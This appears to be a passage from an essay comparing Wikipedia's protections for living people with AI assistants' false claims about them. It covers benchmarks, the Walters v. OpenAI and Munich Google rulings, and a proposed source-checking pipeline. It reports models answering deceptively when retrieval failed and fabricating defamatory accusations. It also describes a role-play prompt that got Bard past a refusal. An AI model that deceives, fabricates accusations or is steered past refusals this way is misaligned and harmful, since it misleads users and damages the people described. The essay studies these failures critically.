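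Copyright owners did much better than people with other complaints. Gesenhues reports in *Wikimedia Foundation Granted Zero Of 304 Content Removal Requests Since 2012* that the Foundation granted 41% of their 58 requests between 2012 and 2014. Section 230 doesn't cover copyright, and a website that ignores a valid copyright notice can become liable. So the Foundation is firm with everybody else partly because American law allows it to be, and partly because it respects its editors.

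Svensson Glad says that a few times a month the Foundation forwards emails from subjects to the volunteer response team and asks whether the volunteers want to do anything. The novelist's complaint could therefore return to the inbox it was first sent to.

### Search engines and courts outside the United States

Some countries give people what is often called the right to be forgotten, which lets them have certain information about themselves removed or hidden from search results. The Foundation opposes broad versions of this right and speaks of a "Right to Remember". When people invoke the right to be forgotten, the Foundation first refers them to experienced volunteers. In the first half of 2015, it received four such requests and granted none.

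People in Europe can instead ask a search engine to stop showing their Wikipedia article for some searches. The article itself stays up. The Foundation says that its pages keep being delisted this way without anyone telling it. In 2016 it tried to join Google's appeal against a French order to hide such results worldwide, and in March 2020 a French court quashed the order. Someone whose article is delisted in Europe can therefore expect American readers to keep finding it.

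She might also sue outside the United States. Rogers told Mullin that people in the European Union can ask a court to order the Foundation to remove something illegal, and that the Foundation must then comply or defend the text. One hearing costs the Foundation around $30,000, and a long case can cost a few hundred thousand dollars. Removing the text might take someone an hour, so a company that cared only about profit would remove it.

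Some people have won in court. In 2018 a Berlin court ordered the Foundation to remove an allegation from an article about a professor, and the Foundation had to remove it from the page's history too. In August 2025 the Foundation removed parts of English Wikipedia's biography of a businessman to comply with a Portuguese court. These removals affect readers everywhere, even in countries whose courts would have protected the text.

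Rogers thinks courts judge sources less well than Wikipedia's editors do. In one German case, the judges thought trade publications weren't good enough and the editors should have used German state media or leading newspapers. Rogers replied that editors often know a field well enough to recognise a good specialist source, even a blog. That may be true of many articles, but Wikipedia's policy forbids editors to use a blog for a claim about a living person unless that person wrote it. Trade publications are different, because they can have their own editors who check articles before publication. Still, the court wanted a high-quality source for a damaging accusation, which is roughly what the policy requires.

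### Paying somebody to improve a biography

People who don't know how to complain, or who don't like the answer they get, can hire someone who knows Wikipedia's procedures. Since 2014 the Foundation's terms of use have required paid editors to disclose who is paying them. Under Wikipedia's conflict-of-interest guideline, they should propose changes on talk pages instead of making them directly. An agent who openly asks for a correction to the novelist's biography and provides a good source is using this process as intended.

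Many paid editors hide the fact that they are paid. In 2013 volunteers linked hundreds of accounts to Wiki-PR, a firm that offered to create and manage articles for clients, and the Wikimedia Foundation sent the firm a letter demanding that it stop. Two years later English Wikipedia blocked 381 accounts belonging to a group that wrote promotional articles for money. The group looked for people and small businesses whose draft articles Wikipedia had rejected and offered to get the articles published for a fee. Its victims couldn't tell the swindlers from volunteers. In some cases the group demanded further payments to protect the articles.

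Secret paid editing also hurts subjects who complain honestly. Editors who have spent years removing flattery written by hired accounts are naturally suspicious when a new account deletes criticism from a novelist's biography. The edit looks the same whether it comes from a publicist or from the novelist removing a false statement about herself.

### Would obeying subjects turn biographies into advertisements?

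Many editors think so, and the policy warns them not to remove legitimate material "simply because the subject objects to it".

If Wikipedia changed biographies whenever their subjects asked, the wrong people would benefit most. A politician with a fraud conviction has more to gain from a clean biography than a novelist with one inaccurate sentence, and can more easily afford help with the request. Readers would soon have no reason to trust a biography, because they would know that its subject had approved it.

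But many subjects don't ask for that much. In the 2010 survey, 11 of the 15 thought their articles were at least somewhat fair, though some of them presumably didn't like every sentence. Our novelist only wants her biography to match the source it cites. Editors can check that in a few minutes without giving her any say over the rest of the page.

Nobody is currently required to check a complaint from the subject of an article. Wikipedia could promise every subject an answer within, say, a week and still leave the decision to its editors. This would help most subjects more than a right to have text removed, and it wouldn't make the articles more flattering. But it would be hard to find enough volunteers, because the response team already answers hundreds of emails a week and article talk pages go unwatched.

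## How assistants come to make false claims about people

When the novelist complains about her Wikipedia biography, she can point to a sentence that somebody wrote, but an assistant has no stored biography of her. A language model generates text by predicting which words come next, as an expert witness explained in OpenAI's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2024), filed in the lawsuit *Walters v. OpenAI*. The predictions depend on the model's training text and on the conversation, which may include web pages the assistant has just fetched. A false claim can start in any of these places.

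### Where false claims come from

Suppose a user asks for a short biography of the novelist. If she is little known, the training data contains little about her but a lot about other novelists. The model can still produce a birthplace, a university and a prize, because biographies of novelists usually mention them. *PhantomBench* (2026), which tests models on concepts that don't exist, cites several earlier studies that found models fabricate more about subjects rarer in their training data. It also found that models treat invented concepts much as they treat rare real ones. So a model answering from memory is probably least reliable about low-profile people, whom Wikipedia's policy protects most.

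A model that lacks the facts can decline to answer. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports results for two small models on SimpleQA, a test of about 4,000 short factual questions, without web access. Their shares of correct answers were similar, 24% for o4-mini and 22% for gpt-5-thinking-mini. But o4-mini answered 75% of the questions wrongly, compared with 26% for gpt-5-thinking-mini, presumably because the newer model declined far more often.

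Similar names cause another kind of error. In 2023 a technologist sued Microsoft, alleging that its search engine Bing, which used ChatGPT, had confused him with a convicted terrorist whose first name differs from his only in the order of two letters. According to the law firm Haynes Boone, the court paused the case and sent the dispute to arbitration, so it had not decided whether he was right. In such a mix-up, every sentence may be true of somebody and may have appeared in a reliable newspaper. Someone who checks that a source supports the sentence will still miss the mistake unless they also check whom the source is about.

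Retrieval gives an assistant documents to work from, but its answer can misstate them. If a newspaper reported that two critics accused a novelist of plagiarism, an assistant may answer that she plagiarised. Retrieval can also fail, and the assistant can answer as though it had worked. OpenAI tested for this by disabling the browsing tools or making them return error codes. It classed 61% of the answers from its o3 model as deceptive, and 11% of those from the newer gpt-5-thinking.

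An accurate summary of a false source is also false. In *The SMeL Test* (2025), researchers gave models 600 simple factual questions, each with an answer from a poor source such as the anonymous forum 4chan, and told them to ignore the unreliable source. Claude 3.7, running without its reasoning mode, failed to decline to answer in 97% of cases when the source was 4chan and 83% when it was "unknown". These models date from early 2025, and newer ones may do better, but the result suggests that telling a model to ignore bad sources may do little by itself.

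The user can also supply the false premise. Jotwell, a site that reviews legal scholarship, gives the example of asking which crimes a particular professor has been convicted of. The question assumes that the professor has convictions, and a model may respond by inventing a list. OpenAI tested models on questions that were unanswerable, badly posed or missing information. Of the questions the models should have declined, gpt-5-thinking declined only 53% and o3 declined 44%.

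Once a false claim is in the conversation, later answers may build on it. *HalluHard* (2026) counted how often models repeated their own wrong references in later replies to research questions. GPT-5 repeated 16 of 299 (about 5%), and its reasoning version repeated 21 of 223 (about 9%). These rates are low, but a user may take a repeated error as confirmation.

### How often assistants get people wrong

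OpenAI's PersonQA test consists of questions and publicly available facts about people. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives results without web access for o4-mini and for gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, two models whose weights anyone can download. It reports wrong answers as a share of all questions, including those a model declined to answer. When declined questions are excluded, the error rates rise to about half for o4-mini and more than three quarters for gpt-oss-20b.

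Models make far fewer of these errors when they can search the web. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) reports that o3 with web search got 2.4% of the PersonQA questions wrong, and that ChatGPT agent, which can operate a web browser, got 4.3% wrong. Blockchain News' *PersonQA Benchmark Reveals Increasing Hallucination Rates in OpenAI Models* gives a second-hand figure of 33% for o3 without search. This is a rough guide at best, because the same report gives 48% for o4-mini, while OpenAI gives 36%.

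Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) report the most recent results in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*. They took pairs of similar scientists from Wikipedia and had a model write a description that fitted both, followed by one fact that ruled one of them out. Other models then had to choose the right scientist, first from the two names alone and then with both profiles provided. Random guessing would get half of these questions wrong. The ranges in the table cover two settings for how much reasoning a model does before answering.

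| Test | Model | Wrong from memory | Wrong with search or profiles |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PersonQA (OpenAI gives no number of questions) | o4-mini | 36% | |
| | gpt-oss-120b | 49% | |
| | gpt-oss-20b | 53% | |
| | o3 | 33% (second-hand) | 2.4% |
| | ChatGPT agent | | 4.3% |
| Similar scientists (2,925 questions) | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6.2–23.9% | 0–0.2% |
| | DeepSeek V3.2 | 10.6–37.2% | 0–3.4% |
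| | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.5–3.1% | 0% |
| | GPT-5.2 | 10.3–11.8% | 0% |

Gemini helped write the scientist questions, so comparing its low error rate with those of other models may not be fair. The researchers also asked each model separately about the facts it needed to answer these questions. With little reasoning, Claude answered both of the extra questions correctly for 76% of the pairs, but still chose the wrong scientist in 19% of those cases. So a model can mix up two people even when it can state the facts that distinguish them.

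Hu and colleagues also checked whether fame made a difference, measuring it by the views, length and external links of each scientist's Wikipedia page. Every model did better when the wrong answer was the more famous scientist, the opposite of what would happen if models simply preferred famous names. GPT-5.2, with more reasoning, chose wrongly 8.2% of the time in those cases and 13.5% of the time otherwise. This is probably because the deciding fact rules out the wrong scientist, and a model is more likely to have learned such facts about somebody famous. Errors were also rarer when at least one of the pair was in the top 1% for fame. These results fit the finding about rare subjects, but even the least famous scientists in the study have Wikipedia pages. There seem to be no comparable figures for people whom the press has barely mentioned.

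OpenAI also tested longer answers, using questions from an older benchmark that asks for biographies of notable people. Its model o3 listed the factual claims in each biography and checked them on the web. According to a chart from OpenAI, about 1% of claims were false for gpt-5-thinking with search switched on, and between 5% and 6% for o3 with search on. But if a biography contains 40 claims, each with an independent 1% chance of being false, the chance of at least one error is about 33%. With a 5.5% chance per claim, it is about 90%.

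These tests count a wrong birthplace the same as a false accusation, so they don't measure how often assistants damage people's reputations. Their answer keys can also be wrong. OpenAI's researchers examined ChatGPT agent's errors on SimpleQA and found cases in which Wikipedia, rather than the agent, may have been wrong. The rates may also have fallen, because companies have released newer models.

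### What an answer lacks that a page has

An assistant writes a new answer each time, so the novelist can ask it about herself, find nothing wrong, and still not know what answers other people have read.

Usually only one person reads a given answer, but some answers, such as search summaries, may show many people the same mistake. A solar company suing Google alleges that customers left after seeing a false statement about the company, according to Haynes Boone. A mistake seen by one reader can also do a lot of damage if that reader is deciding whether to hire the novelist, who may never find out why she didn't get the job. Jotwell's reviewer thinks someone who could prove this happened would have a strong claim, but someone who knows only that a certain question produces a false answer, and not who has seen it, would struggle to prove harm.

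A conversation with an assistant may still leave a record. In the Walters case, both sides could cite a log of the conversation, but it came from a private account, so members of the public could not have read it and noticed the error.

Several of Wikipedia's safeguards depend on features that an answer lacks:

| Wikipedia article | Assistant's answer | Safeguards that depend on the difference |
| --- | --- | --- |
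| One text for everybody | A new text each time | Deleting a claim for all readers, making whoever restores it prove it, locking the page |
| Many readers, any of whom can edit | Usually one reader, who can't correct it for others | Removal by bystanders, talk pages, noticeboards |
| Public history | At most a private log | Tracing where a claim came from, spotting a writer with a grudge, hiding old versions |
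| Edits can wait for a reviewer | Users expect an answer in seconds | Pending changes |
| The subject can look up the article | The subject may never learn of the answer | Complaints by email, lenience towards subjects who edit, deletion on request |

OpenAI's expert argued in the Walters case that the company couldn't feasibly monitor the accuracy of ChatGPT's answers as it produced them, and that doing so would defeat the purpose of a system that writes new text in seconds. This is a good argument against having people review each answer, but a weaker one against automatically checking the few answers that accuse somebody of something.

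Wikipedia's rules about sources, relevance and wording don't depend on any of these features, because an editor should apply them before anybody reads the claim.

### Walters v. OpenAI

Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats Defamation Lawsuit Over ChatGPT Hallucination* (2025) described this as apparently the first lawsuit to allege that a chatbot had produced defamatory content. The dispute began on 3 May 2023, when the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group, sued the attorney general of Washington State. Frederick Riehl, who edited a website about guns and sat on the foundation's board, had a press release about the suit and a copy of the complaint. By OpenAI's account, he pasted parts of the complaint into ChatGPT and got an accurate summary. He then started a new conversation, pasted only a link to the complaint, and asked for a list of the accusations.

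The version of ChatGPT Riehl was using couldn't open links, and its first reply was that it had no internet access. Riehl pasted the link again and got an apology and a summary of a lawsuit accusing the foundation's unnamed treasurer of embezzlement. He asked whether ChatGPT could read the document and pasted the link a third time. The reply was yes, and it named Mark Walters as the treasurer.

Walters was a radio host and gun-rights advocate whom Riehl had known for years. He had never been the foundation's treasurer, and nobody had accused him of embezzling from it. When Riehl asked for the paragraph about him, ChatGPT wrote one. It then wrote the full text of a complaint that didn't exist, according to Walters's lawyer, Monroe (2025), in *Plaintiff's Brief in Opposition to Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment*. Several of the causes described above had combined: the model had no document,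 Riehl asked as though it did, and its later answers built on its earlier ones. The link contained the foundation's initials and the word "Complaint", which may explain why ChatGPT invented a lawsuit involving the foundation.

Riehl searched the web for the accusation and found nothing. The case number ChatGPT had given belonged to an unrelated case. He then called the head of the foundation, who told him the story was made up. He knew within about 90 minutes of getting the answer that it was false, and he never published it. The next day he and Walters typed in the same questions word for word and couldn't get the accusation to reappear. Walters sued in June without first asking OpenAI for a correction.

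The Gwinnett County Superior Court's *Order Denying Defendant's Motion to Dismiss Plaintiff's Amended Complaint* let the case go ahead in January 2024 without giving reasons. On 19 May 2025, Judge Tracie Cason ruled for OpenAI without a trial. Loeb & Loeb's summary, *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C*, lists three grounds for the judgment, each sufficient on its own.

Cason held that the answer wasn't defamatory, because a reasonable reader in Riehl's position wouldn't have taken it as stating facts about Walters. ChatGPT's replies had included statements that it couldn't open the link and that its knowledge ended in September 2021, well before the lawsuit. OpenAI warned of errors in its terms of use, and a line under the text box read "ChatGPT may produce inaccurate information about people, places, or facts." Cason also found that Riehl hadn't believed the accusation.

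That last finding is open to doubt. Monroe quotes Riehl's testimony, in which he called the answers "very convincing" and said "I'm clearly suspecting Mark Walters at this point". OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that Riehl testified he had suspected for a time that the answer described a different, real lawsuit against Walters. A judge who decides a case without a trial is supposed to view the facts in the light most favourable to the side that wants a trial.

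On fault, Walters had offered no evidence of what a careful company would have done differently, while OpenAI's expert testified that the company led the industry in reducing such errors. Walters's lawyer, John Monroe, argued that a prudent person wouldn't release a system that makes up "random false statements about others", according to the ABA Journal. Cason replied that this would make OpenAI liable for every mistake, however careful it had been. She also ruled that Walters was a public figure on gun-rights matters, so he had to prove actual malice. Monroe argued that OpenAI's constant warnings proved it knew ChatGPT produced falsehoods. But according to AEI's *Outcome in Precedent-Setting Libel Case Against OpenAI is Good Public Policy* (2025), Cason required evidence that somebody at OpenAI had reason to know that this particular answer was probably false. That is nearly impossible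 to show when no employee sees an answer before the user does, unless somebody has already complained.

Finally, Walters admitted that the answer hadn't harmed him. He couldn't get punitive damages either, because Georgia law required him to request a retraction first. Monroe replied that a retraction would have been meaningless, since the only reader already knew the truth and OpenAI couldn't use one conversation to retract what ChatGPT had produced in another.

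The ruling comes from a single trial court, and the facts were unusually favorable to OpenAI. The only reader had the real document, knew the accused man and could phone the supposed accuser. Haynes Boone notes that the ruling leaves open what happens when a reader believes the answer, when many people see it, or when the subject can prove a financial loss.

### Is a warning enough?

The ruling on warnings could affect many other cases, because companies can easily add a warning to any assistant. The law professor Eric Goldman wrote in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* (2025) that if warnings are sufficient, lawsuits of this kind are moot.

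The AEI article welcomes that part of the judgment, arguing that the ruling encourages companies to be open about errors and reduce them, and journalists to check what an assistant tells them. A journalist who prints a false answer without checking it can still be liable. That protects the subject when a newspaper might print the answer, but it doesn't help the novelist if an employer believes it and quietly hires somebody else.

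Eugene Volokh argues against relying on warnings in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Large Libel Models*. Users may accept the risk of errors when they agree to the terms of use, but they can't give up the rights of the people they ask about. Admitting uncertainty doesn't normally excuse a false accusation either. A newspaper can't call somebody a child molester and escape liability by adding that the report might be inaccurate, or by printing a general warning on its front page. Somebody who passes on a rumour can be liable even if they say they don't believe it. Labelling a text as fiction does help, but AI companies promote their assistants as generally reliable, which is why people ask them for facts.

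Volokh is more persuasive about general warnings than about the specific one Riehl saw, ChatGPT's reply that it couldn't open the link. That reply was a good reason to distrust the summary that followed. The general warning under the text box is the same whether ChatGPT has given the novelist's correct birthplace or invented a crime. If 1% of the claims in a biography are false, that warning doesn't help the reader find them.

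Readers may also stop taking the warning seriously as assistants improve. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) noted that errors can become more dangerous as models become more truthful, because users who find them accurate on familiar topics learn to trust them on unfamiliar ones. Riehl had already seen ChatGPT invent things, but a user who has had a hundred correct answers has less reason to spend 90 minutes checking the next one.

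Wikipedia's "citation needed" tag is a more precise warning, but it isn't enough for an unsourced, damaging statement about a living person. Editors should delete the statement, because biographies must be fair to their subjects at all times. A warning can at most keep readers from being misled, and it doesn't protect the subject if readers ignore it.

An assistant could attach a warning only to the claims it was unsure of, but it would need a way to identify them. Hu and colleagues tested several standard methods for detecting wrong answers from a small model, Llama 3.1 8B. Methods based on the model's uncertainty ranked a wrong answer as more suspicious than a right one only 53% to 58% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. A program that compared the answers with both scientists' full profiles did so 99% of the time.

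## Making an assistant check its sources before a damaging claim

A model's uncertainty is a poor guide to which of its answers are false, so an assistant should check an accusation against documents before making it. Wikipedia's editors have already worked out which documents are acceptable and how closely they must match the claim. A developer could automate most of that test.

### From draft to answer

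Suppose a user asks why our novelist left her first publisher, and the model drafts this reply: "She published two novels with the firm. It dropped her in 2021 after she plagiarised her first book."

Before showing the user a draft, the assistant splits it into single claims and looks for contentious ones. Suppose the draft says that a writer published two novels and that a firm dropped her after she plagiarised. The claim about the two novels is harmless, but the claims that she plagiarised and that the firm dropped her are both damaging. The word "after" also implies that the firm dropped her because of the plagiarism, which is easy to miss. The assistant should flag too much rather than too little, since a false alarm only leads to an unnecessary search. It should also check the user's question, because answering "Which of her books did she plagiarise?" with a title accepts the accusation.

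The assistant then searches for sources. If it searches only for her name and "plagiarism", it will mostly find pages about plagiarism, whether or not they concern her. It should also search for her name and the publisher's, and for denials and corrections. Suppose it finds four documents:

- a newspaper article reporting that two critics accused her of copying passages in her first book, and that she denied it
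- a blog post in which one of those critics calls her a thief
- a newspaper report that a court found a writer of the same name liable for copying
- an article in a book-trade magazine about her two novels and her move to a larger publisher in 2021

The blog post is self-published, so it doesn't count. The other three sources come from publications with editors, but the assistant still has to confirm that they are about her by comparing not just the name but details such as book titles, age and country. Here it finds that the court case involved a children's author twenty years older. Even if the report of the case had given no such details, the assistant should have rejected it, because the burden of evidence falls on whoever wants to make the accusation.

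Even when the name on a page belongs to the right person, it may be there for an innocent reason. UTS (2026) describes a graphic designer in Sydney who illustrated a newspaper story about an old murder case and received the usual credit. In 2025 Google's AI summaries wrongly identified the designer as the alleged murderer, an error Google quickly corrected. A program that checked only whether the designer's name appeared in the story would have missed the error.

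Finally, the assistant compares each claim with the passages it has left and decides whether to state it, attribute it to somebody, soften it or omit it:

| Claim in the draft | What the remaining sources support | Decision |
| --- | --- | --- |
| She published two novels with the firm | The same | State it |
| The firm dropped her in 2021 | She moved to a larger publisher that year | Soften it to "She left in 2021 for a larger publisher" |
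| She plagiarised her first book | Two critics accused her, and she denied it | Attribute it, but only if the user asks about it |
| She lost her publisher because of plagiarism | Nothing | Omit it |

To soften a claim, the assistant has to claim less. Adding "reportedly" to the original accusation would just repeat it.

The user asked only why she changed publishers, so the corrected answer is that she left in 2021 for a larger one. The critics' accusation has a good source, but mentioning it alongside her departure would imply a connection that nobody has reported. If the user asks whether she plagiarised, the assistant should say that two critics accused her and that she denied it, and link to the article.

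If the search finds no reliable source for an accusation, the assistant's answer should depend on whether the user raised it. If a user asks whether a writer plagiarized, the assistant can say that it found no reliable source for the claim. It shouldn't volunteer to a user who didn't ask that there is no evidence the writer plagiarized, because that user would then wonder why the subject came up.

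### The Munich ruling

In January 2026, someone searched Google for the trading name of a Munich publisher and the German word for "scam", which Google's autocomplete had suggested. The AI Overview, Google's summary above the search results, began with "Yes" and described the publisher as known for dubious business practices. The first source it cited was a law firm's warning about a different company, and the warning didn't mention the publisher.

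The publisher and one of its subsidiaries complained to Google on 2 February. Google replied that it couldn't process complaints sent to that email address, so they complained again through its online form. A search on 10 February still produced a similar text.

On 28 May, LG München I (2026), a regional court in Munich, issued a temporary injunction barring Google from repeating most of the claims. Each violation could cost Google up to €250,000. Google had argued that it was only displaying other people's information. The judges replied that the overview was Google's own statement, mainly because it contained claims that did not appear on any of the linked pages. None of those pages connected the publishers with the dubious companies named in the overview.

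German courts don't expect a search engine to investigate every page it lists, partly because it has no contact with the authors. The judges thought AI Overviews were different, because Google could compare an overview with its source pages without contacting anybody. The last step of the novelist's example is the same comparison. Google told the court that holding companies liable for such statements would make AI in search impossible, but didn't substantiate this.

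The judges left open whether Google has to make the comparison before anyone complains, because these publishers already had. So the ruling suggests that the check is feasible, but it doesn't require companies to run it on every answer.

In a Munich case over Google's AI Overviews, Google's evidence had two faults that would also have led a Wikipedia editor to reject it. According to PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* (2026), Google had to prove that the damaging factual claims were true, and it offered customer reviews from rating websites. The judges found that these were mostly complaints about service and didn't show that the publishers had tricked anyone into a subscription. They also noted that the websites don't verify what people post.

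The publishers lost on two claims. The first, that they worked with a debt collection agency, wasn't damaging enough for Google to have to prove it, and the publishers hadn't shown it was false. The second appeared in neither overview, and the judges wouldn't ban something readers might merely infer. The court's approach is more lenient than Wikipedia's rule against combining sources to imply a conclusion. A company that checked only for explicit false statements might satisfy this court and still leave readers thinking the novelist had lost her publisher over plagiarism.

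The Munich judges also disagreed with the American judge in the Walters case about how people read AI text. Google argued that users know they should check the links, but the Munich judges answered that an overview is a complete statement in itself and gives readers no reason to check it. The user in the Walters case had also received a more specific warning. Walters wanted damages, for which he had to prove fault, while the publishers wanted an order to stop, for which German law requires no fault.

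Both plaintiffs were companies, which Wikipedia's living-persons policy doesn't normally cover. The judges relied on a company's right to its reputation, which German courts derive from individuals' similar right, so the reasoning should help individuals at least as much. But nobody has tested that in this case, and the ruling may be overturned. Foo's *Google to challenge German ruling saying it is liable for AI-generated false claims* (2026) reported on 12 June that Google planned to appeal and considered the errors "specific and narrow". Digital Policy Alert's *Lawsuit concerning false AI-generated statements in AI Overviews* (2026) lists the injunction as in force.

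By the time of the judgment, Google's overviews for such searches had changed, and at least one included a warning not to confuse the publisher with the dubious company. So the system could distinguish between the two, at least after someone had complained.

### Quoting, searching, rechecking and declining

A developer can build parts of this check in several ways. *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?* (Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley, 2023) examines the main ones and finds problems with all of them.

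The strictest method is to let the assistant only quote passages from existing documents, so it can't invent a crime. It can still mislead by cutting a quotation badly. Google once answered a search about what to do when somebody has a seizure by listing things the source said not to do. In the novelist's case, an assistant could quote only the words "plagiarised her first book" from a sentence that began "Two critics claim that she". Henderson and colleagues think a quoting system is more likely to keep the protection of Section 230, an American law, because it resembles the search excerpts that courts have already protected, though it might lose that protection if the cut changes the quotation's meaning.

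Retrieval lets the assistant read documents and then write its own sentences, which is more useful but causes most of the errors discussed in this section. In a 2023 test of AI search engines that Henderson and colleagues cite, the citations fully supported only 51.5% of the sentences, and only 74.5% of the citations supported the sentence they were attached to. Those systems are long out of date, but Bonk (2026), in *German court holds Google liable for false AI Overview answers*, mentions a recent study which found that AI Overviews still regularly contain facts that the cited sources don't support. The novelist's enemies can also exploit retrieval by publishing a page and hoping that the assistant finds it.

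Developers can also check an answer after the model has drafted it. For an accusation, checking whether a particular page supports a particular sentence is more important than checking whether the sentence is true. It is also easier, because checking truth means finding many sources and judging each of them, which programs did unreliably in 2023.

Eugene Volokh suggests an even simpler check in The Volokh Conspiracy's *More Negligence Theories in "Large Libel Models" Lawsuits Against AI Companies*. He proposes that whenever software detects a likely allegation of misconduct, the model should recheck it before the user sees it. He bases this on an exchange with GPT-4, which he asked for ten American law professors who had been convicted of crimes. The answer included one professor who, it said, had only faced allegations of plagiarism. When Volokh asked for more about the allegations, which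 most users wouldn't have done, the model replied that there hadn't been any.

Asking the model a second time takes little compute and would catch some fabrications, but in the Walters case follow-up questions only produced more. A model might also withdraw a true accusation because the second question sounds doubtful. So the assistant should leave the accusation out if the two answers conflict, and still look for a source if they agree.

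Volokh also suggests checking that any quotation exists. If that isn't feasible, Volokh suggests removing quotation marks from answers, because they make a false story look real. Checking is easy when the assistant has retrieved the document, because a program only has to search the page for the quoted words.

The last option is to train a model to decline when it is unsure. But Henderson and colleagues note that training on human feedback, which makes models more helpful, had made them worse at estimating their own certainty. Putting the certainty into words didn't help either. In one study, answers that a model had to give with "100% certainty" were less accurate than those at every other level except 0%.

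Users can also get around a refusal. In 2023, Google's Bard declined to say what Henderson was accused of. When the researchers began the same question with "Be a great private investigator", Bard invented detailed allegations of academic misconduct. This is a good reason to check the draft answer as well as the question, because a false accusation looks much the same whatever the prompt.

An assistant shouldn't slant its answers in the subject's favour any more than a Wikipedia editor should. Training a model to praise everybody would be easier than training it to check its sources, because a program can recognise praise far more reliably than truth. Such a model would rarely defame anyone, but it would also leave out facts like a politician's fraud conviction.

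### Which judgements can a program make?

Models are fairly good at deciding whether a page is a news report, a blog or a press release, though this is harder than deciding whether it contains a quotation. Mehdizadeh, Khazaee and Hilbert (2025), in *Epistemic Substitution*, had Gemini Flash 3.6 sort nearly 600,000 encyclopedia citations into eight kinds of source. The latest version of the study uses articles collected in September 2026. Claude Opus 5 also classified 400 of the citations and agreed with Gemini on 82% of them. Two people then classified 200 of the 400.

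| | Both people chose the same category | Gemini matched them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 150 citations on which the models agreed | 135 | 134 of 135 |
| 50 citations on which the models disagreed | 15 | 3 of 15 |

An assistant could ask two models about a source and treat the source as doubtful when their answers differ. This would double the number of model queries for that step, but it would identify many of the cases that people also find hard. But of 584 citations whose web addresses pointed to the opinion sections of major news sites, Gemini classed 89% as opinion, and it may have classed some of the rest as reporting. This matters for accusations because an assistant shouldn't treat a columnist's accusation as a reporter's finding.

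Models are also good at telling people apart when they have enough information, as they did with the scientists' profiles in Hu and colleagues' test. But the correct answer in that test was always one of two scientists, whereas an assistant has to consider that a page may describe someone it has no information on.

It is harder to tell whether a page supports a sentence, and the study of Wikipedia biographies found that people often disagree about this too. Whether an accusation is relevant is probably the hardest judgement to automate, since it depends on what the user wants to know and how much the subject would suffer.

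An imperfect check can still be useful. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an assistant drafts 1,000 accusations with sources, and the sources support 900 of them. A program checks them all and misjudges 10% of the supported accusations and 10% of the unsupported ones. It lets through 810 supported accusations and 10 unsupported ones, so nearly 99% of those that users read have support, up from 90%. If the supported accusations are true, that exceeds the 95% threshold in the earlier calculation about plagiarism. But the program also rejects 90 supported accusations along with the 90 unsupported ones.

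A Wikipedia editor who deletes a true sentence usually has to wait for somebody else to find a better source. An assistant can immediately rewrite the sentence to match the source it has, so less true information should be lost. If it declines to answer instead, the loss depends on how much it could have answered correctly. On OpenAI's SimpleQA test, a newer model that declined far more often than an older one gave only two fewer correct answers per 100 questions. The models may differ in other ways. Neither could search the web, and they knew few of the answers without documents, so they had few correct answers to lose by declining. An assistant that has found a good newspaper article is more likely to have the answer, so more is lost if it declines.

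The check also takes time because it requires at least one search and several extra model runs. Henderson and colleagues warned that repeated revisions would keep users waiting and could make each answer too expensive. But most answers don't accuse anybody, so they don't need the full check. An assistant could also show the harmless part of an answer first and hold back the accusation until the check has finished, as Wikipedia's pending changes system does with a newcomer's edit.

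### What Grokipedia cites about people

Grokipedia is a useful comparison because a model writes its articles and chooses the sources. Readers can suggest corrections but can't edit the text.

When Grokipedia launched in October 2025, it often cited sites that Wikipedia's editors reject. *What did Elon change?* found at least one blacklisted source in 5.5% of Grokipedia's articles, compared with 0.6% of Wikipedia's. Many Grokipedia articles carried a notice that they were adapted from Wikipedia. Among those without the notice, which Grok had presumably rewritten more, the share was 11.7%, compared with 0.9% for the same articles on Wikipedia. Grokipedia cited the neo-Nazi forum Stormfront 42 times, and Wikipedia never cited it.

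The best evidence about living people comes from the same study, which compared the two encyclopedias' articles on current members of the US Congress and the British Parliament. Grokipedia's articles tended to use a smaller share of high-quality sources and a larger share of low-quality ones. The researchers also read two Grokipedia articles that differed greatly from Wikipedia's versions, and found that Grokipedia gave alleged controversies more prominence. They call this finding anecdotal, and two articles are too few to show a pattern.

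Other articles broke Wikipedia's rules about self-published material. One cited its subject's own X account 99 times. The article about a former Belgian prime minister cited a conversation in which an X user had asked Grok to "dig up some dirt" on him. Grok's answer included a note that some of the dirt was speculative. The sentence citing it was a fairly mild one about public trust after a food contamination scandal, but it had no better source than the model's own earlier output. The researchers found 1,050 links to such conversations. An assistant should therefore reject text written by a model, including itself, unless the text leads to an independent source that it can check instead.

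The later study by Mehdizadeh and colleagues suggests that the difference has lasted. They compared 1,000 of Wikipedia's most edited articles with Grokipedia's articles on the same topics. News reports made up 43.5% of Wikipedia's citations and 30.9% of Grokipedia's. The share of posts, personal blogs and other user-generated material was 4.9 times as high on Grokipedia. Grokipedia also had about 22 citations per 1,000 words, compared with Wikipedia's 34.

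The two studies seem to contradict each other about academic sources. The first found 19 academic websites among Grokipedia's hundred most-cited sites and two among Wikipedia's, while the second found that academic works made up a much larger share of Wikipedia's citations than of Grokipedia's. This is probably partly because the first study counted websites. About 10% of the Wikipedia citations in the second study link to books on Google Books or the Internet Archive, and that study counted most of them as academic. The studies also differ in their samples and dates.

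Neither study tested whether the sources support the sentences that cite them, and the second doesn't separate living people from dead ones, so we can't tell from them how often Grokipedia makes false accusations. They show that a model can give an article hundreds of footnotes, many of them to sources that Wikipedia's editors would never accept for a claim about a living person. Another developer might get better results with stricter instructions about sources.

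### Who would rate the newspapers?

A program can recognise a newspaper article, but somebody has to decide whether the newspaper is reliable. A developer could use Wikipedia's list of source ratings, ratings from researchers, or its own ratings.

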